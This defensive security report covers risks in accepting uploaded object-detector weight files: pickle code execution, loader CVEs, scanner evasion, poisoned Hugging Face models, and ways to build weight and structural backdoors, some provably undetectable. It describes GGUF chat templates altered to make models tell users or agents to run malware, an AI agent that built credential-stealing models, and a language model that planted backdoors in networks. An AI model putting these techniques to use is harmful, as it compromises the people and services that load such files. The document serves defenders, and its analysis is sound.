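A malicious file can also load without any error. The attacker can take a good detector's weight file, insert one extra call and leave the other instructions alone. The loader then runs the attacker's function, discards the result and returns the original detector with its accuracy unchanged.

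### Why YOLO files hold more than arrays

A developer can save only a model's arrays, each with a name. Whoever loads the file must then have code that builds a network of the right shape and copies the arrays into it. PyTorch still uses pickle to save the arrays, but loading them requires only a few harmless functions, so a loader can reject all others.

Common YOLO .pt files contain the whole model instead. They store a Python object with the model's layers, settings and class names, so a program can run the model without knowing its architecture in advance. To rebuild that object, the loader has to use parts of the YOLO software. A loader that accepts only array-building functions therefore rejects harmless YOLO files as well as malicious ones, and an operator who wants to load the harmless ones may be tempted to turn the restriction off.

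Saving whole objects also causes trouble for honest users, because the file refers to parts of the YOLO software by name and may no longer open if a later release renames or moves them. This may be one reason Roboflow requires a particular release of the training software for some model families.

*YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) is a report by the security company Trail of Bits on the risks in YOLOv7, a version of YOLO from developers outside Ultralytics. Two consultants spent four days working out who might attack the software and how, and two others then reviewed the code. The team reported 12 findings, five of them high-severity, and concluded that YOLOv7 wasn't suitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles.

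Their threat model, which describes possible attackers and their routes, includes weight files among the many inputs that can come from outside. Others include configuration files, images, videos and saved states for resuming a paused training run. Most of its scenarios concern an organisation that runs YOLOv7 on its own machines and downloads material from the internet. For example, an attacker might take over an expired website that hosts images for a dataset and use it to poison a small part of that dataset.

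One of the high-severity findings is that YOLOv7 loads pickle files throughout its code. In one place, it looks for a pretrained weight file on the machine, tries to download it if it's missing, and then opens it. Crighton and colleagues describe a file that sends all the victim's credentials to the attacker and then loads a working YOLO model, so the victim notices nothing.

Code hidden in a weight file can also run after the loader has finished. YOLOv7 builds its network from a description of the layers and their settings, and it passes text in this description to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The description often comes from a separate configuration file, but a .pt file that stores a whole model object can also contain one. The training script uses that description if the user supplies no configuration file. An attacker can therefore hide code in the layer settings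 of a .pt file, and the code runs when fine-tuning begins.

Restricting which functions the loader may call is therefore not enough. If an operator's loader accepts the genuine YOLO model class, which legitimate files need, malicious settings could still pass through the loader as ordinary text, and the training script would run them later. Crighton and colleagues recommended removing `eval` entirely.

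The review rates the pickle attack as difficult because the attacker must first get a malicious file to the victim. On a website that accepts weight files, this obstacle largely disappears, since any contributor can upload a file and expect the service to open it. Operators of such sites should therefore accept the review's severity rating but not its difficulty rating.

As one short-term remedy, they advised YOLOv7's developers to accept pretrained weights only from the official repository and to verify each file's checksum, a short value calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. This works for a company that always starts from official weights, but it too is unsuitable for a service that invites users to upload their own, because there is no official checksum to compare those files with.

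The review shows that a popular object detector could combine pickle files, whole model objects and `eval` in a way that gave an attacker more than one way to run code. It covers only one version of YOLOv7's code, from 2023. Ultralytics maintains its own software, so the review is not evidence of how the Ultralytics platform opens uploaded files today.

### Services that load a file on request

These flaws become easier to exploit when a web page lets users choose which file the server opens. Two examples in CVE, a public catalogue of software security flaws, involve LLaMA-Factory, which fine-tunes language models, and GPT-SoVITS, which generates speech and converts voices. Neither tool is a detector.

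LLaMA-Factory's training page lets a user enter the location of a checkpoint, a saved state of a model. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53002* (2025) describes how an attacker could run code on the server by entering the location of a malicious checkpoint. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-53002*, the program used this location to fetch a file named `value_head.bin` from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It then opened the file with PyTorch's loader without restricting what the file could run. The flaw affected versions up to and including 0.9.3, and Debian's *CVE-2025-53002* lists 0.9.4 as the version with the fix.

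The attacker didn't need to upload anything to the server, so a check on uploaded files would have missed the attack. A developer could also protect the main weights but overlook the file for the value head, a small extra layer used in some kinds of training with rewards. Detector software has extra files too, such as the saved states that YOLOv7 uses to resume training, and an operator has to protect every place where the software opens one.

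GitHub Security Lab reported five flaws of this kind in GPT-SoVITS in 2025. In one, the program passed the user's choice from a drop-down menu straight to PyTorch's loader as a file path. An attacker can bypass the menu and send the server a different path, and the program will load that file unless the server checks the path. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49840* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed no corrected version when it appeared that July.

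More than a year later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026) reported a similar flaw in the same program, this time in `/set_model`, an address that accepts requests from other programs. An attacker can exploit it without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, but the rating also classes the attack as complex and dependent on particular conditions at the target, so it may not work against every installation. OffSeq had no record of public attack code or actual attacks on 30 November 2026, but the entry had appeared only that day, so this is little reassurance.

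Detector services offer the same functions, though these cases aren't evidence that Ultralytics or Roboflow has the same fault. A user who fine-tunes an earlier model chooses the file that training starts from, and a user who replaces a running detector's weights chooses the file that the service loads next. Developers can easily write such functions for software that one person runs on their own computer, where whoever chooses the file also bears the risk of opening it. If an operator puts the same code behind a public web page, the operator bears the risk of opening a file that a stranger chose.

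Operators can reduce the risk by requiring users to log in and by letting requests refer only to models the service already stores, rather than to any path or web address. This would have blocked the LLaMA-Factory attack route through an outside repository. It doesn't help if someone has already uploaded a malicious file to the store.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Attackers have already published models that run code when opened. On Hugging Face, the security company ReversingLabs found malware that abused pickle. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts that in November 2026 JFrog traced another set of malicious models to an AI agent.

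On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a small language model. Its files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The model's configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, which started the program if someone loaded the model with the `trust_remote_code` option turned on. Two pickle files contained the same program, so opening either with an unrestricted loader would also have started it.

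Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had produced it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included an API key and a database password, and showed that the attacker was using ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, with GPT-5.4. Nobody has publicly identified the person directing the agent. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

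The account's second malicious model, published five hours after the first, is more relevant to detector services. It contained no weights, so a scanner looking for dangerous pickles would find nothing, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Its code searched for folders and settings that suggest a particular platform for running models, so the attacker may have been targeting a service that loads other people's models. An operator who lets contributors supply Python code for an unusual network faces this danger even if every weight file is safe.

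Two days later, a much larger search found a different kind of attack. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. It found five malicious models, all GGUF files, with 2,428 downloads between them. GGUF is a common format for running language models on personal computers. It isn't pickle, and opening these files didn't run the attackers' code.

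In two of the models, an attacker added a Windows program that lets someone control the computer remotely. It was placed after the end of the weights, where loaders don't read. The attacker then changed the file's chat template, a small script that prepares each conversation for the model. The new template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that unpacks and starts the hidden program, but the user still had to run the command. A different attacker altered the other three models so that a trigger phrase made the template insert an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. An ordinary image detector has no chat template, so these attacks don't transfer to it directly.

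The number of victims is probably well below the 2,400 in the report's title. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and downloading a model doesn't infect a computer. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the attacker uploaded the two models with the Windows program on 22 and 24 November but didn't add the instruction to display the command until 26 November. Anyone who downloaded them before then got the hidden program but not the template that would prompt them to start it.

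This delay matters for services that fetch models from outside. If an operator checks a repository on Monday and loads a model from it on Thursday, the repository's owner may have changed the files in between. The operator should store the copy that passed the check and load only that copy.

Copies of a malicious model can remain on other sites after one site removes it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an exact copy of one file still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models, where it had 173 downloads.

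Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million may sound like a negligible risk. If *q* is the chance that any one upload is malicious and uploads are independent, a service that receives 10,000 weight files has a chance of

$$1-(1-q)^{10000}$$

of receiving at least one malicious file. With five in 3.27 million, this is about 1.5%. But Faisal reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. Using that number instead, since all five malicious models were in this format, raises the result to about 20%.

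Neither percentage is a sound estimate for a detector service. Düzgün's detection tool examines GGUF files, so the count is weak evidence about how many malicious pickles are on the site. A scan on one day also misses anything moderators have already removed. The AI agent's 13 repositories appeared and were removed two days before the scan. Including them would more than triple the total, although several were only tests or stores for stolen data.

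Attackers also have different reasons to use a private upload page than to use Hugging Face, where they have to persuade strangers to choose a model, download it and load it or follow its instructions. The upload page operator's own software may open the file within seconds, perhaps on a machine that handles other customers' work. The attacker needs only one successful upload, and a scan of public repositories would never find the file.

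## Safer formats, restricted loading and file scanners

A service that accepts weight files from users can restrict what its loader may do, scan each file before opening it, or accept only formats that contain no instructions. Researchers have found ways around all three defences, and developers have fixed many of the flaws.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's loader can reject any file that names a function outside a short list. PyTorch added this option, called `weights_only`, in 2022 and has turned it on by default since version 2.6. According to PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the original list covered numbers, text, Python's basic containers, and PyTorch's own types for arrays and their storage, which is enough to rebuild a set of named arrays. Unlike Python's ordinary pickle loader, the restricted loader can't import any further code while it reads a file.

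This default stops many harmless files from loading. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered their models only as pickles. In 219 of them (15%), at least one file needed something outside the list. In a separate test of 252 harmless models, the restricted loader opened 62% overall but none of the 63 YOLO object-detector files, which usually contain whole model objects.

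When loading fails, PyTorch's error message lists two solutions. The user can load the file again with `weights_only` set to false, which can run arbitrary code according to the message, or add the missing function or class to the list of allowed ones. Turning the protection off takes a one-word change, and some libraries make it for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so in its own loading function.

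Extending the list is safer but takes more work. As PyTorch points out, the loader may call any function a developer adds. It may also create objects of any added class and set their contents. The 51 newer YOLO files in Kellas and colleagues' test used 63 different functions and classes. An operator would have to check all of them, as well as what the YOLO software later does with the settings stored in the loaded objects.

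Libraries built on PyTorch need checking too. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious checkpoint run code in PyTorch Image Models, a library of image networks. Version 1.0.26 of the library fixed the flaw.

### Flaws in the restricted loader

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, an attacker could run commands through a malicious file even when `weights_only` was on. *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in OSV's database of software flaws, rates this one (CVE-2025-32434) 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists 2.6.0 as the fixed version. Developers who had followed PyTorch's advice and turned the option on were still exposed until they upgraded.

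Accounts of the cause differ. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, trace it to TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. They found that the loader accepted these files with the option on. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025) summarises their talk at the Black Hat security conference. A separate engine with over 2,000 built-in operations handled the files, and two of those operations let an attacker read and write files on the machine. An attacker who can write files may also be able to run code, for example by replacing a script that the server runs later.

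Hanwate's (2025) Red Hat bug report, *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*, covers the same flaw. In a comment there, Alexander Lent blames an older file format based on tar archives. PyTorch could load this format only without restrictions, and did so even when the restricted loading option was on. Lent identifies a fix that makes the loader reject such files. TorchScript was a problem again at Black Hat Asia 2026, where researchers used it to reach a memory flaw despite the option. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that they demonstrated the attack on a live installation of OpenSearch, a search program. An upload page for detectors needs neither the tar format nor TorchScript and should reject both.

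Another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, affected ordinary weight files. A file gives the size of each array separately from its numbers, and the loader didn't check that the two agreed. If a file gave an array's size as a million numbers but stored only ten, PyTorch set aside a small block of memory and treated the array as if it held a million (Cherny, 2026, *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*). Later operations could then read or overwrite memory beyond the block. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten may be able to run code.

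OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a second cause. The loader let a file apply the instruction for adding dictionary entries to objects that weren't dictionaries, which could also corrupt memory. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

It's unclear how easily attackers can use the flaw. GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation three days after publication. But Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5024* calls the flaw "fully weaponized" and warns that it can affect any service where users upload and run PyTorch models. Someone may have developed a working attack after CISA's assessment. It is safer for an operator with a public upload page to upgrade now than to wait for reports of attacks.

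Detector software often depends on a particular PyTorch release, which can delay upgrades. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in one Debian release as vulnerable. That version has the protective default and the fix for the 2025 flaw, but a server running it is still exposed to the 2026 flaw.

### Scanners that look for known dangers

A scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them, lists the functions they name and checks them against a list of dangerous functions. Hugging Face relies heavily on PickleScan, a free scanner of this kind.

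A list of dangerous functions is never complete, because Python and its libraries offer many indirect ways to start a program. In the 2026 talk *The AI Odyssey*, Sharma mentions a standard Python function that finds another function by its name, given as text. A malicious pickle can name only this lookup function and pass the dangerous function's name as an argument, where it looks like ordinary text. PickleScan reported such files as clean. Its developers can add the lookup function to the list, but attackers can then look for another function that isn't on it.

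Scanners can also fail because they read a file differently from the program that later loads it. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes two such attacks on PickleScan. In one, the attacker gave a plain pickle the extension .pt or .bin. PickleScan relied on the extension, so it looked for a PyTorch archive and stopped with an error, while PyTorch checked the contents and loaded the file. In the other, the attacker put a wrong checksum in the ZIP archive that PyTorch normally uses to save models. This made PickleScan fail, but PyTorch skipped the checksum test and loaded the model.

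JFrog also found a gap in how PickleScan compared names. Its list of dangerous modules included `asyncio`, a Python module that can start other programs, but the scanner checked only for that exact name. When a file used a submodule, which has a longer name such as `asyncio.unix_events`, PickleScan labelled it "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

PickleScan 0.0.31 fixed all three flaws in September 2025, three months before JFrog published them. JFrog advises removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. That rule would have stopped the renamed pickles and the archives with wrong checksums before the fix. Rejecting every "suspicious" file would have stopped the `asyncio` attack, but it would also block harmless models. Kellas and colleagues found that Hugging Face's scanner gave the "suspicious" label to parts of a harmless flair model with over a million downloads.

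### Permitting only what a model needs

A permit list names the functions that a file may use and blocks all others, including dangerous ones that nobody has thought of. JFrog, which sells its own scanning service, prefers a well-maintained blocklist because it argues that overly strict permit lists slow developers down and encourage them to turn security off. Flair's handling of `weights_only` supports this objection, but developers would have less reason to turn off a permit list that suited each kind of model.

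PickleBall creates such lists automatically. It analyzes a library's source code to find which classes and functions the library's models need. This took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a developer has to repeat it only when the library changes. PickleBall then enforces the list when someone loads a model. If the file refers to anything not on the list, PickleBall inserts a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still load when its file contains unneeded records left over from training.

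Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Malicious models missed | Harmless models blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch with `weights_only` | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

Scanners had already found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, so miss rates may be higher for attacks that haven't been discovered. Kellas and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, though they knew of no such attack.

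PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 non-YOLO models, but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. The rest failed because of inconsistent names. For example, PickleBall's list permitted `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while a file called the same class `models.common.Conv`. Developers could probably fix this, but the tested version would have rejected most YOLO uploads.

Checking names is also unreliable if a file can change what a name refers to. *ShadowPickle* (2026) describes an attack on scanners that use permit lists. Many scanners permit `OrderedDict`, a harmless container that PyTorch files commonly use. The attacker's file replaces the module behind that name with malicious code, but the scanner still finds only a permitted name. This version of the attack evaded every scanner in the paper's comparison. Sharma reports a 63% evasion rate for ShadowPickle across ten scanners. PyTorch's restricted loader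 can't import code while it reads a file, which should block this replacement, so the result is mainly evidence against scanners.

### Files that hold only numbers and text

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file has three parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| First 8 bytes | The length of the description that follows |
| Description, in the text format JSON | For each array, its name, number type, shape, and start and end positions; optionally, further text |
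| Rest of the file | The numbers in the arrays |

To load an array, a program reads the bytes between its start position *b* and end position *e* and arranges them in the stated shape. If the array has dimensions $d_1,\dots,d_k$ and each number takes up *s* bytes, a valid file must satisfy

$$e-b=s\times d_1\times d_2\times\cdots\times d_k$$

An array of 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 numbers at four bytes each, for example, must take up exactly 37,632 bytes. The program can check this before it creates the array, which rules out the size mismatch behind PyTorch's 2026 flaw. The arrays must also fill the rest of the file without gaps, so an attacker can't append a program after the weights, as happened with the GGUF files on Hugging Face.

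Safetensors has no instruction for calling a function and can't store a whole model object. This makes it less convenient than a YOLO .pt file, and many developers still use pickle. In March 2025, about 45% of the popular Hugging Face repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed contained at least one pickle model.

Programs that read data-only formats can still have memory errors. In slides published by Black Hat, a security team describes a flaw in software that runs GGUF models. The software copied text from the file into a fixed-size block of memory, so text longer than the block overwrote the memory after it. Operators should limit the length of every field and keep these programs up to date.

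### Code outside the weights

A safetensors file can contain text that other software treats as instructions. In January 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported a flaw of this kind in NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which came from Apple and a Swiss university. All three libraries used a configuration tool called Hydra, which creates objects from a class name and settings but also calls any function it is given by name. In FlexTok, an attacker could put a function's name in the text section of a safetensors file, and loading the model would run that function. Uni2TS also used safetensors but read the name from a separate configuration file.

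Unit 42 found no attacks that used these flaws, and the developers had fixed all three libraries before the report came out. But it counted almost 50 libraries that Hugging Face models use and that rely on Hydra in some way, so others may have the same flaws. Hydra's developers added a list of blocked functions, but an attacker can evade it by calling a blocked function under another name. NeMo's fix is stronger because it finds the object that a name refers to and checks that the object belongs to an expected class or module.

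Many models also come with Python files, because a new kind of network may need code that standard libraries don't contain. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. If a user turns on `trust_remote_code` in Hugging Face's Transformers library, a model's custom code can do anything on the machine that the user's own programs can. The option is off by default, but Cherny found that NeMo turned it on for several kinds of model without telling the user.

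Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs image generators, could execute such code even with the option off. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library checked for custom code and loaded it in separate steps, so an attacker could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them. If the user hadn't chosen any custom code, the library also turned Python's word for "no value" into a file name, `None.py`, and ran that file if the repository contained one.

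A local copy can't change between the two steps, but one variant of the attack bypassed the check for models loaded from a local copy, so operators also had to update the library. Version 0.38.0, released in May 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 can download and save a repository's Python file before asking the user for permission. If the user refuses, the library doesn't run the file but leaves it on the disk, where a later job using the same folder might run it. CERT/CC knew of no fix as of 1 September 2026. Operators can avoid the affected function with untrusted models, and give each job a new folder that they delete afterwards.

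### A procedure for an upload page

The simplest way to avoid opening pickle files from strangers is to have contributors convert their own files. A contributor who trained a YOLO detector already has the software to open it, so the operator can provide a short script that saves the detector's arrays as safetensors. The upload page then accepts only that format, and the contributor picks the type of network from a menu.

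Operators who still want to accept .pt files should convert each one in a temporary virtual machine without network access, passwords, access keys or other users' files, and limit its memory and running time. The machine should run PyTorch 2.10.0 or later and try loading the file with `weights_only` first. If a whole-model YOLO file fails to load this way, the operator can load it there without restrictions, but should then assume that an attacker may control the machine. The machine should produce a single safetensors file, and the operator should delete the machine afterwards. Attackers can target the converter too. Kellas and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Wickens and Schulz on hijacking the conversion of models to safetensors on Hugging Face.

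An attacker may have controlled the conversion, so the operator has to check the resulting file with a separate program outside that machine. The program compares each array's name, number type and shape with those in the operator's own copy of the network. It rejects files with missing or extra arrays, or with values that aren't finite numbers.

The expected shapes can depend on the number of classes. In YOLOv5, the last layers normally produce three candidate boxes at each position in the image. Each box has four coordinates, a score for whether it contains an object and a score for each class. With *c* classes, these layers must have

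$$3(5+c)$$

outputs per position. For the building firm's two classes, "helmet" and "no helmet", that is 21. If the file has 24 outputs, it doesn't match the class list, perhaps because the contributor trained with a third class and forgot to list it.

The operator then builds the network from their own code and copies in the checked arrays. Everything else in the upload needs its own rule:

| Part of the upload | What the operator does with it |
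|---|---|
| Class names | Keeps them as plain text, with limits on their number and length |
| Layer settings | Discards them and uses the operator's own |
| Other text in the safetensors file | Discards it |
| Performance figures | Discards them or marks them as the contributor's own |
| Saved training state | Discards it |
| Python files | Rejects the upload |

Even plain-text class names can be unsafe if the service shows them on a web page. The page must display them as text, not interpret them as HTML, or an attacker could use a class name to run a script in another user's browser.

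Honest contributors also need to know whether the conversion worked. The operator can run the original detector on a few test images inside the temporary machine and compare its results with the rebuilt detector's. Differences could reveal a mistake, such as class names in the wrong order. Matching results don't show that the file was harmless, because an attacker who controls the machine can fake the original's results, and a backdoor in the weights survives conversion.

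This procedure excludes any network for which the operator has no code. If enough contributors want a new type of network, the operator's staff can review its code once and add it to the menu, so that later contributors need to upload only their arrays.

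## Weight files that load safely but misclassify on purpose

A file that contains only numbers can still hold a backdoor, because those numbers determine when the detector makes mistakes. Converting the file to safetensors doesn't remove the backdoor. The uploader can build and test it on their own computer before uploading the file, without access to the operator's training data or anyone else's.

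### Poisoning or editing the weights

An attacker can train a detector on poisoned data and upload the result. Limits on samples per account don't prevent this, because the attacker assembles the whole dataset and can repeat the training until the attack works well. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier of small photos this way 50 times. From the versions that were at least 75% accurate, they kept the one with the strongest backdoor. It correctly classified about 81% of ordinary photos but only 10% of photos with the trigger, no better than guessing among ten classes.

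An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished detector directly. Suppose $p_1$ to $p_9$ are the brightnesses of nine pixels in a corner of the image, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the attacker sets one neuron to calculate

$$a=\max(0,\;p_1+p_2+\dots+p_9-8)$$

The neuron outputs 1 if all nine pixels are white and 0 if their values sum to 8 or less, as they do in most photos. A large weight from this neuron to the verdict "genuine" completes the backdoor.

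Real detectors have no unused neurons, so the attacker has to take over some that the network hardly needs. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, find these by switching neurons off one at a time and checking accuracy on about 100 images. From the neurons that don't affect accuracy, they pick those that already respond somewhat differently to clean and triggered images. They increase the weights leading into these neurons until the two sets of responses barely overlap, then connect the neurons strongly to the class the attacker wants.

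On four image-recognition tasks, these backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The attack used 50 to 250 sample images, which didn't have to come from the training data, and took between a few minutes and an hour.

By late 2026, an attacker could have a language model edit the weights. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five general-purpose language models a network's weights and a written description of the backdoor to add. The language models couldn't run the network or see any examples of its task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed six numbers in a small digit classifier, after which adding a white patch made the classifier read every nonzero digit in the test as 0. Its accuracy on digits without the patch stayed at 95%. In ResNet-18, a common image network, Astra changed 0.75% of the weights. The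 trigger then worked on every test image, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 92.0% to 90.5%.

Three of the other four language models also planted a working backdoor in ResNet-18, but one of them reduced the network's accuracy to 69%, which an operator would probably notice. Wang and colleagues have no complete record of attempts, so their results show that the method can work, but not how often.

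### Backdoors in the network's structure

A network also has a structure, the sequence of operations that it applies to an image. Bober-Irizar and colleagues hid a backdoor there by adding a path from the input image straight to a late layer. Fixed operations on this path look for the trigger. In the simplest version, with brightness *x* running from −1 to 1, each pixel contributes

$$(e^{x}-1)^{10}$$

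This is about 224 for a white pixel but only 0.01 for a pixel halfway between grey and white. A further step keeps the result only where a whole three-by-three block of pixels is white. When the trigger appears, the path's output overwhelms the later layers. On other images, the path adds almost nothing and the network behaves normally. An improved version responds only to blocks that contain both very bright and very dark pixels, so a plain white wall doesn't activate it.

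Training doesn't change any weight in this path, so the backdoor survives even if a user discards all the weights and retrains the network from random ones. When the network was retrained this way on celebrity faces, it labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. The attacker couldn't have chosen that label in advance, because it depended on the new weights. But a deepfake detector has only two verdicts, so an attacker could send one triggered image to find out which one the trigger produces.

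An attacker who alters a finished detector can choose the error precisely. The security company HiddenLayer did this to a YOLO detector stored in ONNX, a format that holds a network's operations along with its weights. The company added a few operations that removed "person" from the results whenever the detector also found a cup. Anyone could avoid detection by holding a cup. The added operations are ordinary comparisons and selections, so a scanner that looks for dangerous functions will not flag them.

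Operators can remove all such structural backdoors by building the network from their own code and copying in only the weight arrays, which leaves out the added operations. Poisoned and hand-edited weights still load unchanged, because their arrays have the expected names and shapes.

This also lets through backdoors that began as an extra layer. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, add a layer just before the output, plant the backdoor in it after training, and then fold it into the output layer by multiplying the two sets of weights:

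$$\hat W_{out}=W_{out}W_{bd}$$

The finished network has its original structure again and gives the same results as the one with the extra layer.

A service that accepts whole ONNX graphs has to compare each graph with a known one or search it for unusual paths. HiddenLayer sells a scanner for this, but buyers can't easily compare such products. According to the 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, no mainstream benchmark includes detailed annotations of structural backdoors.

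### The undetectability theorem

Some backdoors can't be found by any practical test, if common cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. They distinguish black-box undetectability, where the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box undetectability, where the tester also sees the weights.

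Their black-box construction works for any classifier *h* and relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update came from them. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. To apply this to images, the attacker can treat the main content of a picture as the message *m* and the least significant bits of some pixels, which people can't see, as a possible signature *z*. The backdoored detector is

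$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's verdict} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two detectors can disagree only on pictures with a valid signature, so a tester who found such a picture by sending queries would have forged a signature. If one value of *z* in $2^{128}$ is valid, a trillion random pictures have a chance of about $3\times10^{-27}$ of including one, and no efficient way of choosing pictures does much better, because the signature scheme is secure. Seeing examples of the attack doesn't help either, because the signature of one picture isn't valid for another. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most cryptography already depends on them.

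A tester who can read the weights may still notice the part of the network that checks signatures. White-box undetectability needs a different construction, which Goldwasser and colleagues give for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Honest training draws the $g_i$ at random, leaves them fixed and learns only the $w_i$. The attacker chooses a secret pattern *k* and draws the $g_i$ so that every $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an image then shifts each cosine by about half a turn:

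$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+k)+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

Every term changes sign, so the verdict flips. To anyone without *k*, the $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient way to tell the difference would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so even a proof that the attacker ran the right training program on the right data doesn't rule out this backdoor.

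### The gap between the theorem and ordinary detectors

Neither construction is easy to use through an upload page. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working signature backdoor for image classifiers, but checking signatures takes a lot of computation, and the method requires that nobody else sees the weights, which an operator who receives the file does. The signature check also needs its own neurons, so the arrays would have the wrong shapes unless the attacker fit it into the existing network. Resizing or compressing an image can also destroy a signature in its least significant bits, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can protect against small changes.

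The white-box construction applies to networks whose first layer stays random, whereas ordinary detectors train all their layers. It also gives the attacker less power than it seems to, because anyone who has one image with and without the trigger can subtract them and obtain *k*. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone who has never seen *k* can efficiently make alterations that work even better. Their own construction fixes this weakness and works in deep networks, but it still needs a fixed random first layer.

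Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closest to ordinary detectors. They alter the last layers of trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18. To each group of weights *w* that they modify, they add random noise *η* and a small amount *ξ* of a secret pattern *s* with few nonzero entries:

$$\tilde w=w+\eta+\xi s$$

They prove that telling the backdoored weights from $w+\eta$, the original weights with only the noise added, is as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the noise alone doesn't change any classification, so the comparison is with a clean classifier. On a standard set of small photos, the backdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points.

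Eggen and colleagues object that honest training doesn't produce weights with this noise added. An operator could therefore refuse any file that appears to contain such noise, even without knowing whether it has a backdoor, and the proof doesn't rule out that policy. Their own attack on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, another common type of image network, adds no such noise, but they only conjecture that its backdoor is undetectable.

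### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested one such defence in the same paper. Instead of scoring an image once, the operator adds different random noise *δ* to several copies and averages the scores:

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta)\big]$$

If the trigger changes the image much less than the noise does, the averages with and without it are nearly equal, no matter where the backdoor is in the network. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and more noise makes the detector less accurate. For deepfake detectors, noise probably has the same drawback as blurring.

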